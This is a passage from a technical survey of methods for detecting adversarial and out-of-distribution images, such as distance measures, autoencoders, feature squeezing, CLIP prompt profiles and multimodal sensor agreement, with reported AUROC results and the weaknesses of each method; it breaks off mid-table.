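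One weakness is that the operator needs examples of bad inputs to learn the layer weights. In the main experiments, these examples came from the same source as the test inputs. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the check on images altered by a one-step attack instead. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the collection, this reduced detection of house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9% at an FPR of 5%. In other pairings, detection barely changed. Tuning on the one-step attack also worked well against Carlini–Wagner, with an AUROC of 0.939.

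*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class means with a single mean for all the data and detected both unfamiliar and attacked images almost as well. The method can therefore be used with encoders trained without labels.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective even when attackers knew less about the protected model and transferred adversarial examples built on a different network. Several of these early detectors failed outright against attacks designed to evade them.

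### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder measures distance from normal data without storing any of it. Its encoder E compresses an input into a shorter vector, and its decoder D tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Training on clean data minimises the reconstruction error:

$$s(x)=\|x-D(E(x))\|^2$$

An autoencoder compresses each input into a short vector and then reconstructs the input from it. The vector can't store every detail, so the autoencoder has to rely on the regularities of clean data. It should reconstruct inputs that lack those regularities less accurately, so the detector flags any input with a large reconstruction error.

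Small perturbations are hard to detect by measuring distance from normal data in pixel space, but each layer of a model can magnify a difference in its input. If five layers in a row each doubled a difference too small to see, it would become 32 times larger. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, therefore trained separate autoencoders on the features at several layers of the protected model.

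One detection method uses the reconstruction error and the length of the compressed vector at each chosen layer as inputs to a final classifier. The error measures how far an input is from the surface of normal data, while the length indicates whether it sits in an unusual place along that surface. The error was more useful, which suggests that attacks mainly push features off the surface. A one-step attack was already visible in early layers, but stronger attacks such as Carlini–Wagner kept the features close to normal for several layers and became easy to detect only near the final layers.

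However, a poor rebuild is not guaranteed, because a capable network may also reproduce inputs unlike those in its training data. *Picket* stopped training early to limit this effect with corrupt rows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a modern image generator trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures that were absent from its training data.

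Another version compares predictions instead of pixels. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, a page of documentation for the company's software library Alibi Detect, describes an autoencoder trained so that the protected model M gives the same class probabilities for a clean input x and its rebuild x′. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$s(x)=\sum_i M(x)_i\,\ln\frac{M(x)_i}{M(x')_i}$$

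If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before rebuilding and 0.85 and 0.15 afterwards, the score is about 0.01. If the probabilities afterwards are instead 0.20 and 0.80, the score is about 1.15.

By default, training does not require the reconstruction to look like the original image, so it can land in a different part of the input space, where a perturbation designed for the original should no longer work. The documentation suggests a threshold that 95% of the training inputs pass, which implies a false positive rate of about 5%. The system can use the model's prediction on the reconstruction instead of rejecting a flagged image, so a false alarm does little harm when the model assigns the original and the reconstruction to the same class.

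### Training on known faults

An operator who has collected examples of faulty inputs can train a classifier to recognise them. Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, did this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups. Its score is a weighted sum of features:

$$s(x)=w^\top\phi(x)+b$$

The vector φ(x) concatenates the features from the last hidden layer of a frozen image classifier with the classifier's class probabilities, sorted by size. For CIFAR-10 this gives 2,048 + 10 = 2,058 numbers. Training the SVM sets its weights w and offset b. Unlike the distance measures, the SVM can give a large weight to a feature that separates the known faults from good inputs, even if that feature hardly affects an input's overall distance from normal data.

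The faulty group contained corrupted images, images from other collections, adversarial examples, and ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. It was compared with an equal number of images that the classifier got right. On the combined faults, the SVM had an AUROC of 0.969 for CIFAR-10, 0.931 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 for ImageNet, compared with 0.925, 0.886 and 0.881 for the classifier's highest class probability alone. Gorbett and Blanchard highlight higher figures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, 0.973 and 0.957, but those come from adding the SVM to classifiers that had been trained on outliers.

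The gain is largest where the classifier is wrong with high confidence. Among CIFAR-10 images to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.99999, its confidence was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.513, compared with 0.922 for the SVM. This test left out one strong attack, projected gradient descent, because the combined SVM had failed to detect it. An SVM trained specifically on that attack detected it almost perfectly.

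The features also distinguished harmless damage from harmful damage. Gorbett and Blanchard trained SVMs to separate each kind of faulty input from images that the classifier still labelled correctly despite blur, noise, compression or other corruption. The AUROC was at least 0.956, and was lowest for corrupted images that the classifier got wrong. This is good evidence that a check sensitive to fine detail doesn't have to flag compressed photographs, though an operator would need examples of both kinds of damage.

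Faults that are missing from the training data are harder to detect. When the researchers left out the one-step attack, the AUROC for detecting it fell from 0.999 to 0.822, while for house numbers it fell only from 1.0 to 0.987. Other SVMs could tell most of the faults from one another with an AUROC above 0.9. This helps explain the loss, since a boundary fitted to some faults may be in the wrong place for another.

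Li and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding an extra class for unfamiliar objects to an image classifier. The classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### GeoDetect and encoders for images and text

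The experiments above used classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies all four distances to encoders trained on images and text. It tests two versions of CLIP, as well as ALBEF and TCL, which add a network that combines image and text features.

Their theory starts from the observation that these models' embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Clean embeddings lie close to a surface formed by the directions of greatest variation, and attacks push embeddings away from it. From this they derive a theorem that, on average, an attacked embedding is farther than a clean one from random clean embeddings.

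Moving a point off a surface does not always increase its average distance to points on that surface. The centre of a circle of radius 1 is at distance 1 from every point on the circle, while two random points on the circle are on average 4/π, or about 1.27, apart. The derivation also assumes an attacker who moves the embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution, which an attacker trying to avoid detection would not do. The measurements are therefore more informative than the theorem. In one version of CLIP, attacked embeddings did vary more in directions that clean data rarely use, and their ten main directions captured less of their variation.

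The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, in ten steps. For the CLIP version based on ResNet-50, the distance to the ten nearest of 128 clean embeddings had an AUROC of 0.997 on ImageNet and 1.0 on four other collections. At a TPR of 95%, its FPR on ImageNet was 1.6%, or about 16,000 false alarms in the million-image example. A method based on how well an image matches the class names had an AUROC of 0.861 on ImageNet and only 0.411 on CIFAR-100.

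These results depend on which features the attack targets. Against attacks on ALBEF's image embedding, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.999 on ImageNet. When the attack targeted the fused image and text features instead, its AUROC fell to 0.814, and that of nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.986 to 0.519. For TCL, on a task that matches photographs with captions, the same change of target reduced the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 0.961 to 0.329. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that attacked images usually lay closer to the clean reference set than other clean images did, the reverse of what the theorem predicts. These distances used only the image encoder's output. LID, which also used the fused features, scored 0.847 in this case.

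Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested informed attackers, who subtract a multiple of the detection score from the quantity they are trying to maximise:

$$L_{\text{main}}(z,z')-0.1\cdot s(z')$$

The first term rewards moving the embedding z′ away from the original z, and the second rewards a low score. The attackers knew the scoring method but calculated the score with a different set of clean images than the detector used. The table gives the AUROC on Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs, for attacks on the image embedding.

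| Encoder | Photographs | Nearest neighbour, ordinary attack | Nearest neighbour, informed attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | COCO | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CLIP, transformer | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| CLIP, transformer | COCO | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
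| ALBEF | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF | COCO | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TCL | Flickr30k | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| TCL | COCO | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The researchers conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, which is a fair description of LID on COCO but not of nearest-neighbour distance. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best measure against ordinary attacks but was easier to evade than LID, falling to chance in two cases and never staying above 0.75. Several other checks published in 2026 use these distances as baselines, usually against ordinary attacks.

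### Unusual features and different data

Even without an attacker, distance may be the wrong thing to measure. Li and colleagues argue that distance-based methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. They identify two ways in which the answers to these questions can differ.

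Distance-based detection can fail because the encoder may give familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what sets a dog apart from both. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it classified 95% of test images correctly, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

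Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in four larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real check would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those features. That is somewhat too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, and a check can also use earlier layers, as Lee's group did.

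The other failure occurs when the useful features exist but variation in irrelevant ones hides them. Suppose clean embeddings have 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distances average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An unfamiliar object that shifts one feature by three standard deviations adds only about 9, which is within the ordinary variation. If the check used only that feature, clean scores would average 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an extra 9 would stand out.

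To measure the effect, Li and colleagues again used information that a real check would not have. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an operator cannot choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will arrive.

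A better description of normal data doesn't solve this, because the probability that an unfamiliar source (OOD) produced x depends on a ratio:

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\ \text{increases with}\ \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Distance and density checks estimate how likely an input is under the familiar distribution, but not how likely it is under the unfamiliar one. In one of the paper's examples, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. A distance check gives −2 a higher anomaly score than 1 because −2 is farther from the familiar mean. But −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one, while 1 is equally likely under both.

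The same conflict appeared in real features. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis method with one that treats all features alike, which yields ordinary Euclidean distance. As they did so, the fit to familiar ImageNet images got worse and the detection of unfamiliar ones got steadily better. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis distance outperformed Euclidean distance. Neither measure is best for every kind of unfamiliar input, as one would expect from the objection.

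An encoder can learn from far more than a few classes, and Li and colleagues accept that this broad training generally helps because it gives the encoder more features that might set a new object apart. But they found errors when they tested whether the largest DINOv2 model, a predecessor of DINOv3, could separate ImageNet from similar images of other classes. Indistinguishable features caused an error of more than 5%, and irrelevant features caused further errors.

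The best reply to the objection is a theorem published before it. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that distance is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs if they all lie more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. Their method accepts an input if it is within τ of some clean example and flags it otherwise, which is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the clean examples fill in the familiar region. No fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution unless that region has a known maximum size.

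The theorem shows that distance can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but only if there is a gap between their regions in feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that it is not enough for the regions not to overlap. The dogs and cats had no gap between them, so no amount of clean data would have made that check work with the same encoder.

Most of the evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* concerns new kinds of objects. A successful attack is easier to detect in one respect, because it has to change the protected model's features, whereas a dog can produce entirely normal-looking features in a cat detector. But a new object's features are fixed, while an attacker can search for a perturbation that brings the features close to those of normal data. GeoDetect's informed attackers did this by adding a single term to their objective.

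## Text prompts and small image changes as tests of an image

A distance check compares an image with other images. Other checks compare it with a slightly altered copy of itself, or with short sentences that may or may not describe it. These checks can expose attacks that a distance check misses, because an image's embedding can lie among those of clean images and still move unusually far when the image changes slightly.

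### Simplifying the image

A photograph of a cat remains recognisable after slight blurring, but an adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, and blurring may undo it. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses this difference to detect adversarial images. The method simplifies, or "squeezes", the image, runs the protected model on both the original and squeezed versions, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much. The protected model acts as its own encoder, and the operator only has to calibrate a threshold.

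The check uses three kinds of squeezer. One reduces the number of levels that a pixel can take. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the new value is

$$v'=\frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}$$

At one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so an attacker who raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated dots. Non-local smoothing averages each small patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image. No squeezer works against every attack, so the check applies several and keeps the largest change:

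$$s(x)=\max_j\,\|g(x)-g(T_j(x))\|_1$$

Here g gives the model's class probabilities, Tⱼ is a squeezer, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If squeezing changes the probabilities of three classes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the score is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean calibration images exceeded it. The check then flagged 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between types of attack. On CIFAR-10, the check caught every test example of the usual form of the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 21% of one-step attacks, which are older and much cruder. The researchers suspect that the check misses crude attacks because they make larger changes, which squeezing does not remove.

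Squeezing can also change the model's predictions for clean images, which weakens the check. The thresholds were 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, on a scale that ends at 2. A score of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved to other classes, and squeezing alone caused at least that large a shift for about one clean image in twenty. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore makes the check miss more attacks. At an FPR of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, it caught only 62% of successful attacks.

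In a small test on MNIST, informed attackers succeeded 68% of the time when they could change pixels without limit, and 1% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. But *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already defeated an earlier version of the check with attacks adapted to it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the check on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by making standard attacks stronger.

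*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes ten randomly altered copies of each image, using flips, shifts, blur, masked areas and JPEG compression. It summarizes the results in five numbers, including how often the predicted class changes and how similar the features in early and middle layers remain. The AUROC ranged from 0.961 for a one-step attack to 0.883 for geometric attacks, which rotate, shift or bend the image. The system also includes a separate network, which raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 90.7%. That network was trained on examples of the same five kinds of attack used in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system detects unfamiliar attacks.

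### Ten descriptions of damage

A4D, the CLIP check that uses ten descriptions of damage, needs neither an altered copy nor access to the protected model. Let uⱼ be the new image's similarity to description j, and let mⱼ and dⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of that similarity among the 200 clean images. The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,\frac{u_j-m_j}{d_j}$$

The weights wⱼ are those of the first principal component. Suppose there were only two descriptions, whose similarities to clean images were 0.20 ± 0.02 and 0.18 ± 0.01 and tended to rise together. Both weights would be 0.71. An image with similarities of 0.24 and 0.19 is two standard deviations above the first mean and one above the second, so its score is 0.71 × 2 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.1.

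The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because the component describes the variation among clean images equally well if the sign of every weight is flipped. Someone therefore has to decide whether high or low scores are suspicious, and A4D treats high scores as suspicious.

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D on seven attacks against four image classifiers. PGD (projected gradient descent) and BIM repeat the one-step attack in small steps, AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and Square searches through random square-shaped changes without using the classifier's gradients. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The table gives A4D's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet.

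| Attacked classifier | One-step | PGD | BIM | AutoAttack | Square | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.963 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.850 |

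None of these attacks targeted CLIP, so its embeddings shifted only as a side effect, yet the shift was easy to detect for most attacks. On ConvNeXt, however, Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's own features did better than A4D. It averaged 0.889 over six attacks with tuning for each attack and 0.834 without it, compared with 0.828 for A4D. On ResNet-34, Mahalanobis distance without tuning averaged only 0.389, well below chance, so A4D was far more consistent across classifiers.

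The researchers attribute the weak results on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool to the shape of the perturbations. These two attacks concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, while the others add something like noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. To test this explanation, the researchers extracted the edges of 200 images and of the perturbations added to them. The two sets of edges matched more closely for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool than for the other attacks.

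The size of the perturbations would also explain the results. Both attacks keep their changes as small as possible, whereas the others could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and smaller changes move CLIP's embeddings less. Testing edge-following perturbations of the same size as the noisy ones would help separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much of this detection requires a learned encoder. Krakover and colleagues compared A4D with a simple estimate of image noise based on wavelets, which separate coarse detail from fine detail. Against the one-step attack, the wavelet estimate matched A4D on Wide ResNet and beat it on ResNet-34, by 0.996 to 0.947. The CLIP-based A4D did better against other attacks. Its AUROC against Square was 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the wavelet estimate, which was no better than chance against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

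*FeatureLens* (2025) also does without an encoder. It computes 51 hand-designed features, such as frequency, gradient and texture statistics, and trains shallow classifiers on them. The classifiers detected attacks, including new ones, with high accuracy and relied mainly on the frequency and gradient features. Many attacks evidently leave a trace in the pixels that a check can find without analyzing the picture's content.

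The wording of A4D's descriptions matters in ways that are hard to predict. "An image with noise" is one of the ten, but "A noisy image", which means the same to a person, barely separated attacked images from clean ones for any attack. The descriptions therefore seem to work because their embeddings happen to point in a useful direction, and only partly because of their meaning.

Krakover and colleagues chose the descriptions by hand, based on how well they performed on validation images. No part of A4D is trained on attacked images, but its design depended on them. The team also used a validation set with attacked images to choose the principal-component weighting, which averaged an AUROC of 0.925 on that set, compared with 0.910 for a plain average. The seven AUROCs averaged to get 0.925 are identical to the main results for DeiT-Small, so the DeiT-Small row of the table is probably not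 an independent test.

None of the attackers tried to evade A4D itself. Its score changes smoothly with the image, so an attacker who knew the descriptions could add the score to the attack's objective, as GeoDetect's informed attackers did with distance.

### Seventy prompts and three altered copies

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses 70 prompts about ordinary content instead of damage, in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP is also the protected model. It classifies an image by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a ship", and the attackers alter the image so that the wrong sentence matches best. The detection method compares the same image with the 70 other prompts.

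It condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers. Of these, 28 are statistics for the seven categories, four for each, including the mean and the highest similarity. Two more measure how the similarities are spread over the categories. One of these two is the entropy, which is highest when all categories have equal shares. For one test image it was 1.923, close to the maximum of ln 7, or 1.946, so the check has to rely on small differences between categories.

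Another eight numbers come from a graph that links each prompt to those with the most similar text embeddings. An image should be about equally similar to closely related prompts, and the graph's energy measures departures from this:

$$E(x)=\sum_{(i,j)}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

The sum runs over the linked pairs of prompts, sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. If the link strength is 1, two linked prompts with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 add 0.0001 to the energy, and two with similarities of 0.25 and 0.15 add 0.01.

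Two Mahalanobis distances compare the similarities in the image's two strongest categories with those of clean images. Another two numbers apply the idea behind feature squeezing. The check makes three weakly altered copies of the image, using changes such as small shifts, mild blur and slight adjustments of contrast, and measures how much the embedding and the 70 similarities move. For the embedding z, the measure is the average cosine similarity between the original and the copies a(x):

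$$S(x)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{a}\operatorname{sim}\big(z(x),z(a(x))\big)$$

The last number is the length of the embedding, which is always 1 under the paper's definition and so provides no information. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far first trained a separate detector for each attack. Across three datasets, three versions of CLIP and five attacks, the AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When they trained detectors on PGD alone and tested them on the other four attacks, the lowest AUROC was 0.901, for Flow, an attack that bends the image slightly. These detectors' AUROC against Carlini–Wagner was 0.904 to 0.987, far above A4D's. But the comparison is unfair to A4D, because these attacks targeted CLIP and so had to move its embeddings.

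CLIP's classification confidence was a much less reliable signal, with AUROCs from 0.583 to 0.9998. Still, with one version of CLIP, it beat the attack-specific detectors on four of the five attacks on Tiny ImageNet, so the 43 numbers are not always worth computing.

To find out which features matter, the researchers trained the detector on different groups of them, using PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

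| Features | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| Categories and Mahalanobis distances | 0.953 | 76.5% |
| Categories and graph | 0.967 | 84.0% |
| Categories and stability | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| All 43 | 0.987 | 92.9% |

The two stability numbers helped more than the eight from the graph. No test used the stability numbers alone, so it is unclear how much the prompts add. The full detector's error rates are nearly the same as those in the million-image example, where only one alarm in 540 was real.

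Stability also takes the most computation, because the encoder has to process four images instead of one. On an A100, a graphics processor used in data centres, the full check took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13 without the altered copies and 6 for nearest-neighbour distance. The full check would take about eight hours for a million images on one A100.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that took the detector into account. The detector's mean AUROC over three attacks fell to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. The means had been about 0.99 when the same three attacks ignored the detector and a separate detector was trained for each attack. The distance measures did worse than the detector against the informed attacks, with means of 0.656 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and 0.648 to 0.752 on STL-10.

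This is some evidence that a profile of many features is harder to evade than a single distance. The evidence would be stronger if the paper explained how the attackers balanced fooling CLIP against evading the detector. A complicated score is harder to optimise against, so a weakly optimised attack would make this detector look better than the simpler ones.

### Training CLIP to recognise attacks

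An operator can also adapt CLIP itself instead of designing features by hand. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, leave CLIP's own weights unchanged and train two small additions. One is an adapter A, which modifies the image embedding f:

$$f^*=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f$$

The number α sets how much the adapter changes the original embedding. The other addition is a pair of learned prompts, each a series of vectors that take the place of words, followed by a label such as "Clean" or "Adversarial". Training adjusts the vectors until images match the right prompt. Learning the prompts replaces the search for good wording that A4D required, but requires attacked images for training.

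The additions have 0.59 million trained parameters, about a twentieth as many as ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues trained them on 1,999 clean photographs of faces and 8,000 attacked ones, 1,000 for each of eight attacks. On a test set of 106,344 images, accuracy was at least 99.8% for every attack. The task was not very hard, since an ordinary ResNet-18 trained as a detector reached 97.9% against the one-step attack.

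Results varied more when the team trained the detector on one attack and tested it on the others. They measured these results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for clean and attacked images. A detector trained on the one-step attack scored at least 94% on six of the other attacks but 84% on TIPIM, which is designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition. Detectors each trained on one of four other attacks scored 86% to 89% on TIPIM. All eight attacks use a model's gradients, and they include neither Carlini–Wagner nor DeepFool. The team did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

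Zhang and colleagues train their detector on labelled examples of both natural and attacked images, and its drop in performance on TIPIM is what one would expect from an ordinary classifier facing an unfamiliar attack. This fits poorly with their description of the method as learning what natural images look like, so that any attack stands out.

According to the paper, the clean faces came from CelebA and the attacked ones were made from CelebA-HQ, a reprocessed version of the same collection. If that is accurate, the detector could have learned to recognise the reprocessing as well as the attacks, which may help explain its near-perfect accuracy.

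### False alarms from JPEG compression

Ordinary image processing caused errors in the checks that Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) developed in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. The checks were meant to protect deepfake detectors, networks that judge whether a picture of a face is real or fake, by recognising fakes altered to fool those networks.

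The first check cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed, giving 24 numbers per image. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, used these numbers to separate attacked fakes from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.981. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of the clean fakes as attacked.

Kim and colleagues then altered twenty real photographs in harmless ways and compared the resulting numbers with the typical pattern for attacked images. JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 80 produced almost the same pattern as an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96. Light random noise gave a similarity of 0.89, and stronger noise gave 0.68.

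The researchers next ran the check on the 24,404 test images of a deepfake competition. These came without any record of their processing, so the team estimated the JPEG quality from the block patterns that compression leaves behind. False alarms rose steadily as the estimated quality fell:

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 2,445 | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
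| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |

Across all images in the table, the rate was about 27%. The second premise, that acceptable inputs do not show the trace, fails here for one of the most common types of image file. The attacked fakes were made to survive compression, which may have increased the resemblance.

Noise is therefore a poor substitute for compression when testing for false alarms. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.99 under Gaussian noise as evidence that natural damage does not trigger its detector. In Kim's experiment, strong noise also looked quite different from an attack, but the check still failed on compressed photographs.

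Kim and colleagues then tried Mahalanobis distance and found that compressed photographs lay farther from normal data than attacked images did, the opposite of what they had expected. With one deepfake detector's features, the AUROC for telling attacked images from compressed photographs was 0.022 at a JPEG quality of 60 and 0.182 at 80.

A method combining distances from five layers of DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 1.000 in a pilot with 100 images per category, but on the full test set it detected none of the attacked images, including the team's own 1,002. The researchers had recalculated the means and covariances on the larger set, which raised the average distance from 224 to 1,514, so the pilot's decision boundary no longer applied. Five attempts to repair the method recovered at most 4.4% of the team's attacked images. The fourth premise, that a threshold set on old data works on new data,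 clearly failed here. The perfect pilot score was also weak evidence, because 100 images are far too few to estimate how around a thousand features vary together.

The team then returned to the idea behind feature squeezing. They smoothed each image with a 3 × 3 median filter and measured the change in a deepfake detector's output:

$$s(x)=|f(T(x))-f(x)|$$

Here f is the logit, the detector's raw score before it is converted to a probability. Using the logit matters because even a large change in it barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1. With one detector, smoothing shifted the logit by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. When the researchers calculated the shift from rounded probabilities instead, the average for attacked images fell to 0.30 and the difference between attacked and real images disappeared.

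Kim and colleagues tried the method on six deepfake detectors built on the same CLIP encoder but trained in different ways. With the best of them, EFFORT, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.98 for four sources of attacked images. With the other five, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. The share of CLIP's weights that training had changed did not explain the ranking, and they did not determine the cause.

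JPEG compression also weakened this check. At a quality of 80, EFFORT's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at 70 and below, no combination of filters the team tried gave a usable signal. About 27% of the images in the table above have an estimated quality below 70.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues did separate attacks from compression. They applied three filters, measured how far each filter moved the features in one layer of another deepfake detector, and combined these shifts with the change in the detector's output. The combination distinguished attacked images from photographs compressed at a quality of 80 with an AUROC of 0.998, so attacks and compression moved the features in different ways, as a check sensitive to fine detail requires. But the combination had to learn from examples of both, and the researchers expect operators would have to refit it for every detector and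 every new source of images.

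## Agreement between sensors, images and captions

Many systems receive several views of the same thing. A car may carry cameras, a laser scanner and radar, and a news photograph comes with a caption. A check can compare these views and flag the input if they conflict, even if each looks normal by itself.

Such a check assumes that neither an attacker nor an accident can change all the views in a matching way. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are wrong together once in a million readings, and the check misses the error only if their false readings also agree. If a single cause such as fog can disturb all three, they may be wrong together as often as 1% of the time. The readings alone do not show whether the failures are independent.

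### Finding the source that disagrees

Combining several sensors does not by itself protect a model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked models that combine three sources, perturbing one source at a time. One model detected road users in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, from a colour image, a laser-scanner depth map and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. Its average precision for cars, a score that falls with both missed cars and false detections, was 93.5% on clean data. It fell to 14.3% when only the colour image was perturbed and to 1.6% when only the laser data was perturbed.

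Their remedy is the odd-one-out network. A frozen encoder for each of the k sources produces a feature vector zᵢ, and the network compares all k vectors. It gives k + 1 probabilities: one for each source being the one that disagrees, and one for all of them agreeing. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln o(z)_{k+1}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln o(z_i^*,z_{-i})_i\right]$$

Here o is the network's output, zᵢ* stands for the features of source i after an attack, and z₋ᵢ for the untouched features of the other sources. The first term rewards the network for recognising that clean sources agree, and the others reward it for identifying the attacked source. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and giving it 0.5 adds 0.69.

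The model reduces the influence of a suspicious input rather than rejecting it. It combines the features from k sources in k + 1 ways, once with all the sources and once without each of them, and averages the results using the network's probabilities as weights. If the network assigns a probability close to 1 to the laser data being wrong, those data hardly affect the outcome. The method needs at least three sources, because a conflict between two shows that one is wrong but not which one.

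Yang and colleagues tested the network on three tasks. Guessing would name the right source 25% of the time.

| Task | Sources | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Attacked source correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
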